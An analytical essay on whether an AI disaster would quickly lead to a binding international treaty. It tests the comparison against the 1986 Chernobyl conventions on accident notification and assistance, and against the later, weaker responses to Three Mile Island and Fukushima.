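# Would an AI disaster lead quickly to a treaty, as Chernobyl did?

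## The prediction and how to test it

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Five months later states adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents, which is very fast for international law. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 they agreed only on voluntary measures. Some AI researchers, policy analysts and company executives expect artificial intelligence to follow the Chernobyl pattern, in which a serious disaster leads governments to accept rules they had refused for years.

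An AI disaster, in this sense, is an event that causes serious harm and in which the behaviour or use of an AI system is a main cause. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, summarises the three categories of risk in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which had contributors from more than 30 countries. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to engineer a pathogen. A malfunction causes harm that no user intended, as when an AI system that controls a power grid fails and the failure spreads to other systems. Systemic risks arise from society's dependence on AI. If banks, hospitals and food distributors all rely on the same few providers, a simultaneous failure at those providers could stop all of them. A real crisis may involve more than one category, as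 when a cyberattack sets off a market panic.

The type of model also matters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. If the company that made it runs it on its own servers and sells access, the company can switch it off. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Its maker cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines, even if a government orders the company to withdraw the model.

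### Who expects a disaster to bring agreement

The bluntest version of the prediction comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote one of the field's main textbooks. In New Delhi in February 2026, he spoke about his private conversations with the heads of AI companies. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, one of them had told him that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it "would get governments to regulate". Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes a fuller account that Russell gave on a podcast. In that account, the executive compares a future in which a disaster leads governments to step in with one in which they stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later.

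Russell thinks competition explains why an executive would want governments to step in. He believes that each of the leading chief executives wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, because competitors would overtake the company that stopped and its investors would remove the person who stopped it. Russell adds in the podcast that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. If competition is the problem, regulation in one country does not solve it, since rivals elsewhere can carry on. One could therefore argue that governments that regulate will also sign a treaty, but the unnamed executive, as Russell reports the conversation, does not make that argument. The executive's remark is anonymous and relayed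 by a scientist who is himself urging governments to act, so it is decent evidence of what some insiders believe but poor evidence of what governments would do.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects an AI disaster soon. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the *Guardian*, in an interview reported by Landymore (2026) in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He pictures an attack on the energy supply, by AI agents acting alone or directed by criminals or hostile states, that causes a long failure of power grids or of the financial system. He thinks the world could recover, and that leaders other than Donald Trump would "sit up and take notice". Taking notice falls well short of agreeing to a treaty, and Hinton's prediction excludes the president of the country where many of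 the largest AI companies are based.

In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international AI governance is deadlocked and that better summits will not end the deadlock. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers care more about getting access to the technology than about restraining it. Regulators are also badly outspent. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026, whereas Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change these positions because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block them and makes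 inaction look worse than coordination. They do not wish for a crisis, but they claim that the response to one could bring "rapid, binding and international governance change" if governments, companies and institutions have prepared for it.

Their own evidence supports "change" better than it supports "binding". They name Chernobyl as a disaster that forced states into binding conventions, but mention it only in passing. None of the three crises they study in detail produced a treaty within a year. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, a coordinating body, and to the Basel III rules on bank capital, which have legal force only where countries write them into their own law. WannaCry, extortion software that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017, led to reforms in Britain but very little internationally. In their cautionary example, COVID-19,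 the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, but its member states did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025. Even then, they judge, critical guidance was either missing or non-binding. They blame the disputed origin of the virus, the politicisation of expertise and a weak central institution, and they expect more from a crisis that has a clear cause and harms all the major powers alike. Elsewhere in the paper they call globally agreed, binding action to stop crises escalating through autonomous systems "decades away at best", which is hard to reconcile with much confidence in a quick treaty.

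The proponents also conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that governments will not agree to a treaty without a disaster, which a treaty concluded in calm conditions would refute. The second is that a disaster will make them agree, which a disaster followed by no treaty would count against. Russell's executive is mostly making the first claim, which could be true even if a disaster didn't lead to a treaty. The comparison with Chernobyl concerns the second claim, since it is about what happens after a disaster.

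### The "Chernobyl moment" as a warning

Many people who invoke Chernobyl are not predicting a treaty. Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist who spoke at a large AI conference in Beijing in June 2026, told *Wired* that almost everyone in the field agrees that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Casper did not elaborate, but Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, interprets this as fear of both the catastrophe and lasting damage to AI's reputation, like the damage nuclear power suffered.

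Russell also used the comparison this way at a conference in Singapore, covered in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. He said the response to an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would go beyond regulation, with people saying "shut it down" and trillions of dollars of investment going to waste. His advice was "Don't wait for Chernobyl." Such a public revolt could lead to national bans and cancelled projects without any agreement between governments. Remarks like Casper's therefore don't support the forecast of a treaty, even though they also refer to Chernobyl.

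### The policy window

The idea that a disaster briefly makes large changes possible has a standard form in political science, which John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the top of the US federal government's agenda. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently of each other. The problem stream holds the conditions officials have come to see as needing action. The policy stream holds the solutions specialists have worked out, often years before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and changes of office-holder. When the three meet, a policy window opens, and people with a favourite proposal try to push it through before the window closes. A disaster draws everyone's attention to a problem and may shift the politics, but it does not supply a worked-out solution.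 Wilkinson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, and note that these windows close as attention moves on, interests regroup or another crisis arrives. Kingdon was writing about a single government, but a treaty requires the window to open in several countries at about the same time.

### What makes an agreement binding

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, by which they intend to create legal rights and duties. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. "Convention", in its general sense, is a synonym for "treaty", but a "declaration" may or may not be binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations. Documents like the Rio Declaration are voluntary measures, as are guidelines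 and action plans that states endorse without any legal obligation to follow them. Lawyers call these measures soft law, and they can still influence what states do.

A treaty does not bind any state on the day negotiators finish the text. If governments drafted a treaty on AI accidents at a conference, the conference would first *adopt* the text, which fixes its wording. Under the default rule, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, so a treaty can be adopted even if some states object. States may then *sign*. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet express consent to be bound, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body through which states negotiated the 1986 treaties. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat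 the treaty's purpose. A state consents by *ratifying* the treaty, usually after its government has obtained any approval its constitution requires and passed any necessary laws. A state that did not sign can often join later by *accession*, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines *entry into force* as the moment a treaty becomes legally binding. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Treaties typically set their own condition for entry into force, such as a minimum number of ratifications, and meeting it can take a long time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, dates from 1969 but didn't enter into force until January 1980.

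### A test with three outcomes

With these terms the prediction can be made checkable: *within twelve months of an AI disaster, states including the United States and China adopt a binding agreement in response to it.*

Twelve months is more than twice what the 1986 treaties took, so the limit is not harsh, but it is short enough that the disaster would plausibly be the reason for the agreement. The limit does exclude treaties that take longer to agree. The Pandemic Agreement, for example, clearly came out of COVID-19 but would miss the deadline by more than four years. The prediction still needs a deadline because it is about speed, and without one it could never be proved wrong. The twelve months should start with the disaster itself, even if governments take months to find out what happened, because slow discovery is one way a policy window could go unused.

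The United States and China must both be among the states adopting the treaty, because they lead the development of AI and a treaty without them would not cover most frontier models. Since a two-thirds vote can adopt a text over a minority's objections, both countries must support the text, not just attend the conference. A treaty between only the two of them would count, but a European treaty, a summit declaration, a new American statute or a joint pledge by companies would not. Adoption is still a lenient standard, because neither country needs to have ratified the treaty by then.

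"A binding agreement" is still too vague, because agreements can require very different things. The least demanding is a notification treaty, which obliges a state to warn others of an accident that may harm them. The government has to accept some embarrassment and give up some secrecy after an accident, but companies remain free to build what they like. A safety-standards treaty obliges states to run the technology to agreed safety rules. Governments would then have to impose constant duties on their own developers, and would probably have to let others judge how well they did so. A development-limits treaty bans or caps some kinds of development, such as training models above a set size. The two leading countries would each have to give up part of an advantage they are racing to secure, and trust the other not to cheat. Such a treaty would directly provoke the objections that Wilkinson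 and colleagues describe, American reluctance to constrain industry and Chinese reluctance to admit inspectors.

A forecast that does not name one of these outcomes cannot be checked. Suppose a blackout of the kind Hinton describes happens in March, and by December the United States and China have both adopted a treaty that requires states to report serious AI incidents but does not limit training. Someone who had predicted that "a disaster will force governments to act" would claim to have been right, and so would someone who had predicted that governments would never restrain the AI race. Neither forecast is specific enough to settle the argument. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind", which is surely true, but almost any aftermath would confirm it. Probabilities also need to refer to a specific outcome. A person might reasonably give a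 notification treaty even odds after a given disaster and a development-limits treaty one chance in fifty, and a single figure for "a treaty" would hide the difference.

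## How states made two treaties in five months after Chernobyl

Two treaties followed Chernobyl. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report accidents that may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms on which one state can ask another for experts and equipment. Neither obliges a government to build or run its reactors more safely, and a treaty on safety standards took eight years.

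### From the explosion to the treaties

The Soviet government did not warn other countries after the explosion in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected abnormally high radiation. Moscow acknowledged an accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation, and even then played down its seriousness, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared Chernobyl with possible AI disasters. The first public Soviet statement, that evening, was a few sentences long.

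On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a statement at their summit in Tokyo. They criticised the Soviet Union for not reporting the accident and called for an international convention on sharing information about nuclear emergencies. They still expected nuclear power, if "properly managed", to supply a growing share of the world's electricity.

Hans Blix, the former Swedish foreign minister who directed the IAEA, was in the Soviet Union that same week. According to his account in the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Soviet authorities had invited him and two nuclear experts a week after the accident. They received long briefings and saw the damaged plant from the air. The authorities also promised to give the IAEA information for an analysis of what had gone wrong.

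Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. In a televised address that day, he proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, including a system for promptly warning of accidents. The next day the Austrian chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, called in parliament for treaties on notification and assistance. Australia had been promoting the same two treaties since early May.

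On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft both treaties. The Board is the group of member states that oversees the agency between annual conferences. In June it asked for a special session of the General Conference, in which every member state has a seat. The rules required such a session within 90 days, but the Board preferred a slightly later date, just before the ordinary annual meeting, so the delegates suspended the rule when they arrived.

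Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains both drafts and a summary of the final day's debate. The United States, the Soviet Union and China took part, as did Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. The agency's staff had prepared drafts in advance. The experts approved both texts by consensus, meaning nobody blocked them, although several delegates put their complaints on record.

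Soviet specialists explained the accident in detail only after that, at a meeting of more than 500 nuclear experts from 25 to 29 August. Blix opened the meeting by pointing out that schemes for notification and emergency response already existed, according to *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), a British participant's report. The drafters had finished ten days before they heard the full Soviet account. They could do so because everybody already knew that the radiation had come from a Soviet reactor and that Moscow had not warned anyone, which was all they needed to know to write a notification treaty. To write a treaty on reactor design or operator training, they would have needed the explanation first. After an AI disaster, states might likewise be able to agree on warnings before investigators had worked out why a model behaved as it did, but they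 could hardly agree so early on how to prevent a repeat.

The General Conference adopted both treaties on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. The IAEA's circular on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the notification treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986. The assistance treaty followed on 26 February 1987. The speed of entry into force is less impressive than that of adoption, because each treaty took effect 30 days after only three states had consented, and a state could consent by signature alone, without ratification. Argentina's delegate called the small number of states required "a worrying indication of the interests which lay behind the convention".

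The largest nuclear powers took longer to join. The Soviet Union ratified both treaties on 23 December 1986, China ratified the notification treaty on 10 September 1987, and the United States ratified both on 19 September 1988, almost two years after adoption. The Chernobyl treaties would therefore not count as quick if the test were ratification by both superpowers within a year.

### The drafts already existed

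The experts who met in July 1986 were largely turning existing advice into law. In February 1982, the IAEA's Board asked for a study of how states could help each other after a nuclear accident, partly because the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had drawn attention to emergency planning. A group of experts met that summer and recommended a set of standard terms, which another group wrote in April 1983. The IAEA published them in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310). In May 1984, experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, worked out when and how a state should warn its neighbours. Their advice became the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985).

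Both documents were voluntary models for agreements between neighbouring states, but much of their content, and some of their wording, went into the treaties.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Treaties of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| When to warn | A release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same phrase, with "for another State" added |
| A more exact trigger | Warn the neighbour at once if the plant's emergency plan calls in outside authorities and its planning zone crosses the border | None |
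| What to report | The plant, the time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures | The same, plus the known or assumed cause and a forecast of the release |
| Planning before an accident | Joint plans, exercises and exchange of data about the plant | Contact points that other states can reach at any hour; further planning is optional |
| Control of foreign helpers | The host state has overall control, and the helpers' own leader directs their work | The same |
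| Paying for help | The host state pays unless the two states agree otherwise | The helper may offer its services free, and must consider the needs of developing countries when deciding |
| Disputes over assistance | Arbitration if either side asks for it | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice if either side asks for it, but a state can opt out |

The main change was that "should" became "shall". States that joined the notification treaty now had a legal duty to notify any state that an accident might affect, not just neighbours with which they had agreements. Sweden's delegate described the new duties as "of a type which had not previously existed in the multilateral field". In other ways, the treaty is weaker than the voluntary 1985 guidelines. It has no trigger tied to a plant's own emergency plan and no joint exercises, and it lets states avoid judges and arbitrators. Argentina's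 delegate complained that the drafters had left out much of the guidelines, and wanted technical committees to keep working on the missing parts.

Cold War tensions did not stop Soviet and American experts from agreeing on the substance in 1984, which qualifies the remark in the Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues that those tensions "had previously blocked" such conventions. States had not been willing to make the substance binding. On the last day of drafting, the American delegate said that his government had put forward a proposal in 1981, but that until recent months other countries "had not been ready to adopt such conventions". Austria's delegate likewise thought that turning the guidelines into treaties had taken considerable political will. Chernobyl supplied that will or, in Kingdon's terms, changed the politics stream when the policy stream already held a solution.

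The IAEA also gave the negotiators somewhere to meet. The Option Space argues that without it, states would probably have needed years to create a forum that both Cold War blocs trusted. The Soviet Union was already a member, so it did not have to accept an invitation from a Western government. The agency's staff also included nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft treaties. Nobody can prove this counterfactual, but a four-week drafting session of 62 states would have been hard to arrange from nothing.

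### Why Moscow wanted an agreement

Gorbachev called for an international regime before the IAEA's Board had decided to draft anything. His support for a treaty about reporting accidents may seem surprising, since the Soviet Union had caused this one and tried to conceal it. His reasons are partly a matter of inference, but the Soviet position makes sense given the treaty's benefits and drawbacks for the Soviet Union.

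The Soviet Union wanted to keep building reactors. Blix quoted Gorbachev as saying that a world economy without nuclear power was impossible to imagine. But nuclear power depended on public tolerance, which was falling. According to Blix, politicians in many countries were promising to freeze or close nuclear plants at home, and some were making demands about particular plants in neighbouring countries. Other governments that wanted nuclear power also needed public support. Italy's delegate said that developing it without that support would be difficult and inadvisable, and Indonesia's delegate hoped the treaties would restore confidence in the safety of nuclear power. A visible international response was in the interest of all these governments, and probably most in the interest of the Soviet Union.

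Negotiating a new treaty also suited the Soviet Union, because it encouraged people to blame the Soviet silence on a gap in the rules rather than a breach of them. Luxembourg's delegate, for instance, spoke of the "dangerous absence of a fixed mechanism for co-operation". Australia's delegate argued that states already had a duty to warn others of serious environmental harm under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. If so, the Soviet Union had broken the law in April. The chairman of the drafting session insisted that the treaties took nothing away from any existing duty.

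Moscow could claim some of the credit. When the experts approved the texts, the Soviet delegate presented them as first steps towards the regime that Gorbachev had suggested on 14 May. The Option Space also cites *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, which made a promise to share information fit more easily with Soviet domestic politics.

The treaties required little of the Soviet Union. They dealt with future accidents and did not oblige it to compensate anyone for Chernobyl, redesign its reactors or admit inspectors. Moscow would probably have been less willing to agree if they had. After an AI disaster, the government of the country where the model was developed might also prefer a modest treaty to a collapse of confidence in its industry, but the Soviet example is not evidence that it would volunteer for a demanding one.

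### When a state must warn others

The duty to notify depends on four conditions in Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The accident must involve a facility or activity of a state in the treaty, or of people or companies under that state's jurisdiction or control. It must release radioactive material or be likely to do so. The release must have crossed an international border or be capable of crossing one. It must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

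The treaty does not define "radiological safety significance" or name anybody to decide whether an accident meets that threshold. In practice the state where the accident happened decides, since only it knows about the accident at first. The Dutch delegate pointed out that the same government would have to judge both how much radiation was significant and how likely it was to reach another country, and that both judgements were uncertain. Switzerland's delegate added that European governments had applied international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so even honest officials might disagree about what was significant.

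Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a more objective test, under which a state would have to notify others if an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Suppose a reactor near a border leaks and the government evacuates the surrounding villages while the wind is blowing away from the border. Under their proposal, the government would have to notify its neighbours because it had ordered an evacuation. Under the adopted text, officials can decide not to notify them if they judge that the wind will hold and that no other state faces a significant risk. If the wind then turns, the neighbours have lost hours in which they could have prepared.

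Some experts objected that the proposal went beyond what the Board had asked them to draft, and it was left out of the text. The Dutch delegate accepted the vaguer wording on the understanding that it would still cover an accident requiring a large emergency response outside the plant. Australia urged states to notify in cases of doubt. Those statements are in the meeting record, which a lawyer could cite, but not in the treaty. Italy's delegate was dissatisfied and withheld his agreement to the treaty's scope in August, but Italy joined the consensus in September.

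### What the state must report

Once the duty applies, the state must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the agency. The first message covers what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send the details that others need to protect their people. These include:

- the facility involved and the known or assumed cause of the accident;
- the amount, composition and height of the radioactive release, as far as practicable;
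- weather and water conditions, radiation measurements and a forecast of how the release will develop;
- any protective measures taken or planned outside the plant.

The state has to provide only the information it has at the time, but it must send updates until the emergency ends. It must also answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is "reasonably practicable". Every member state must name a contact point that others can reach day and night.

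The IAEA's main role is to pass the notification on to other states and give further details to member states that ask for them. The treaty gives it no power to visit the site or demand the plant's records. An earlier draft article would have required affected countries to send the agency their own radiation readings, so that everyone could follow the spread of the material. Negotiators removed it because these readings might overlap with the information from the government reporting the accident, a decision Argentina's delegate regretted. The system therefore relies heavily on the reporting government, which has the most reason to be embarrassed.

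### How the treaty handles military accidents

The hardest argument in the drafting session was about nuclear weapons. The treaty does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons or releases from weapons tests. It does cover "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes military reactors, and the Swiss delegate saw this as an important step.

Seven states, including France, India and Japan, had proposed that the treaty cover every kind of nuclear accident. Australia's delegate said that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favoured the widest coverage at the start of the talks. The United States was clearly one of the other two, because until the day before the talks ended its delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons activities, even an implicit one. He cited national security and argued that weapons accidents posed too small a danger to the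 public to need detailed rules. India's delegate replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

On the last day, the delegates compromised on Article 3, under which states "may notify" in the case of other nuclear accidents, as they were already free to do. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese delegates all indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents that might affect other countries, and Japan's delegate hoped that states would treat the article as a real legal obligation. Most of the other delegations had wanted a duty to notify, but they accepted a promise because otherwise there would have been no treaty. India's delegate complained that the text would let some countries "get away with what they wanted" while everyone else followed the rules.

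France had supported wider coverage, but its delegate added another qualification, saying that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information if disclosing it could endanger national security. The treaty contains no such exception. France's willingness to say this openly suggests how states might interpret their duty to share information when an accident involves something they regard as secret.

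### How states can avoid a court

If two states disagree about whether one should have given a warning, they must first try to settle the dispute themselves. After a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. However, Article 11(3) lets a state opt out of one or both procedures when it joins, and other states then cannot use them against it.

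France said during the drafting that it reserved the right to make such a declaration, and Indonesia said it would opt out if it joined. The IAEA recorded that Peru restated its objections to compulsory settlement at the closing meeting. The United States, the Soviet Union and China also opted out. The duty still legally bound these three states, whose participation mattered most, but no other party could use the treaty's procedures to take them before a judge or arbitrator.

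### What the drafters left out

The two 1986 treaties contain no rules about who pays for damage abroad. Two older treaties, agreed in Paris in 1960 and in Vienna in 1963, made the operators of nuclear plants liable for harm, but the Soviet Union had joined neither. Austria's delegate called the question of compensation urgent and described the compromise on the new treaties as "at a comparatively low level". Luxembourg's delegate thought it unacceptable that, under the assistance treaty, a state that caused an accident could send help to its victims in another country and then ask that country to reimburse the cost. He said his government was very unlikely to sign.

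No state brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union, although the fallout had led several European governments to take protective measures and farmers had lost produce and income. The lack of treaty rules only partly explains this, since a government could have tried to rely on the general law of state responsibility. Countries with reactors may also have been wary of setting a precedent that a neighbour could later use against them. In 1988, states linked the Paris and Vienna treaties so that victims in countries belonging to one could claim under the other. They strengthened the Vienna rules in 1997, but neither change reopened the question of Soviet compensation.

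The treaties also lacked binding safety standards and international inspection, although Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, proposed both at the September session. He wanted the IAEA to write mandatory standards for all nuclear plants and send its own specialists to check that states obeyed them. He pointed out that the agency already monitored nuclear sites to stop the spread of weapons. Blix was sympathetic to some basic mandatory rules but explained that states had few of them because reactors stay in one country and differ in design and location. Aircraft and ships obviously need common rules because those from different countries share airspace and sea lanes. The IAEA had published many safety standards, but governments were free to ignore them.

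Member states were not ready to change that. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the same session, reaffirmed that each country "is itself responsible" for the safety of its nuclear facilities. The conference sent Austria's proposals to the Board for further consideration.

States did not adopt a treaty on safety standards, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Western governments were worried about the ageing Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe. The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Each state must have safety laws, assess its plants, prepare for emergencies, and keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It must also report on its performance at regular meetings, where other member states question it. The convention sets general principles instead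 of detailed technical standards, and it does not provide for international inspectors or penalties. It entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion.

The most useful part of the Chernobyl precedent for forecasting an AI treaty is the difference between the treaties that took five months and the one that took eight years. States quickly accepted a duty to report an accident after it happened, and standard terms for voluntary help. Brazil's delegate was pleased that the treaties had no financial implications, and the American delegate that they would not in themselves require more money for the IAEA. More demanding proposals would have restricted how governments ran their reactors, exposed them to claims or opened military activities to scrutiny, and the negotiators postponed them, made them optional or dropped them. The precedent therefore supports a forecast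 that an AI disaster could lead to a notification treaty within a year. It gives very little support to a forecast of a safety-standards treaty in that time, and none to a forecast of a treaty limiting AI development, because nobody at the IAEA was negotiating a cap on nuclear power.

### How well the treaties have worked

The notification duty has seldom applied, because few serious releases have crossed borders. The IAEA has nevertheless built a permanent communications system around it. Its *Operations manual for incident and emergency communication* sets out how governments, international organisations and the agency should exchange information in an emergency, so officials no longer have to improvise as they did in 1986.

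The treaty's weakness showed most clearly in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No state reported an accident. France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety used the measurements and weather data to place the probable source between the Volga and the Urals. Later research by a large group of European scientists pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

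Even if the release came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the treaty. The amounts that reached other European countries were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that the release had no radiological safety significance for them. But the French institute estimated that a similar accident in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. The test that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986 would have required a warning whenever a state took such measures. As in 1986, other countries learned of the release from their own instruments, but this time the suspected state never acknowledged it.

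The assistance treaty has been more useful, though for accidents much smaller than Chernobyl. Panama asked for help under it in 2001, after a hospital had given cancer patients excessive doses of radiation. Georgia did so in early 2002, after radioactive sources abandoned in the Soviet period had burned three men who found them in a forest. A government that admits a problem by asking for assistance gets something it needs in return, whereas sending a notification may bring only blame.

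## What Fukushima and Three Mile Island show about the conditions

Chernobyl alone can't show which of its features mattered. Fallout crossed borders, the Soviet Union hid the accident and draft rules already existed, but perhaps the treaties would have followed even without one of these. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 offer a comparison, because neither led to a new treaty.

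### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. Even so, about 140,000 people left the area voluntarily, according to The Option Space. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

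After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission, whose findings led the federal regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows owners how their plants compare, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of competitors. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012.

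Other governments took an interest in the accident but did not ask for a treaty. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the US State Department passed the regulator's reports to many countries, including some that were only considering nuclear power, such as Ireland and Venezuela. The IAEA reassessed its safety standards but kept them voluntary. In 1982 it began sending teams of experts to review the safety of individual plants, but only where the host government invited them.

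The Option Space gives two reasons why no agreement followed. The accident harmed no other country, and it exposed failings that the United States could correct by itself rather than a gap in international law. The second reason is only half right, because there was also a gap in the law. In 1979 no general treaty obliged the United States to warn Canada of a nuclear accident, just as none obliged the Soviet Union to warn Sweden in 1986. With no fallout to warn anyone about, only specialists had much reason to notice the gap, but their concern helped bring about the guidelines behind the 1986 treaties. The American industry's institute also became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which plant operators formed after 1986. A disaster that fails the twelve-month test can still make a treaty more likely after the next one.

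### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast, and the tsunami that followed wrecked much of its safety equipment. The operators could no longer cool three of the reactors, and the fuel in them melted. Within a month, Japan had raised its severity rating of the accident several times, finally to level 7, the highest on the international scale. Only Chernobyl had received that rating before.

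Although the two accidents share a rating, much less radioactive material reached other countries from Fukushima than from Chernobyl. *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident*, by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), has the most thorough figures. Averaging the published estimates, the committee found that Fukushima released about 10% as much iodine-131 and about 20% as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl, two of the radioactive substances that matter most for health. Fukushima released less partly because its reactors stood inside containment structures, which held back most of the radioactive material even after the structures failed. Chernobyl's reactor had no such structure. Because of the wind, about 80% of what Fukushima released into the air fell on the Pacific, whereas Chernobyl's fallout came down largely on Europe. People outside Japan received less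 than 0.01 millisieverts from the Fukushima accident in the first year, compared with the roughly 2 millisieverts that a resident of Japan gets annually from natural sources.

Chernobyl and Fukushima at first displaced about the same number of people within their own countries. ASNR's *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires* (2021), a summary of UN figures by France's nuclear safety authority, gives 116,000 people evacuated in 1986 and about 118,000 in Japan, including 30,000 who left on official advice. (News agencies often give 160,000 for Fukushima, probably because they also count people who left without being told to.) Soviet and later authorities moved another 220,000 people between 1989 and 1992, when the 1986 treaties were already in force. Neither the number of people displaced in the first months nor the severity rating can therefore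 explain why one accident led to treaties and the other did not. This weakens the case that a "Chernobyl-scale" AI disaster would force an agreement by its scale alone.

Japan was also much quicker to tell people. According to the IAEA director general's report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the Japanese nuclear regulator issued its first message about the earthquake's effect on nuclear plants within 30 minutes. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03 that day, and the government announced it at a press conference at 19:45 and explained its evacuation orders at 21:52. Official contact with the IAEA was difficult at first, but improved after the director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Japan and the agency stationed liaison officers in Tokyo. The IAEA concluded that governments needed to apply the arrangements for notification and assistance better. It did not find that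 a duty to notify was missing, as one had been in 1986.

### The voluntary plan of 2011

The IAEA moved almost as fast as it had after Chernobyl. Ministers met in Vienna in June 2011 and asked Amano to draft an action plan. *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*, by the Reuters journalist Fredrik Dahl, described an early draft under which the agency would have checked a tenth of the world's reactors over three years. By the end of August, the third draft only encouraged countries to host such reviews, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011).

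The agency's Board adopted the final plan in September, six months after the accident, and all 151 member states endorsed it. Its 12 actions and 39 sub-actions, which ranged from safety assessments to emergency planning, were all voluntary. Dahl reported that the United States, India, China and Pakistan had resisted any move towards compulsory outside inspections. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark complained that the plan did not go far enough. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, called it a "sound beginning" and wanted governments to focus first on assessing their own plants.

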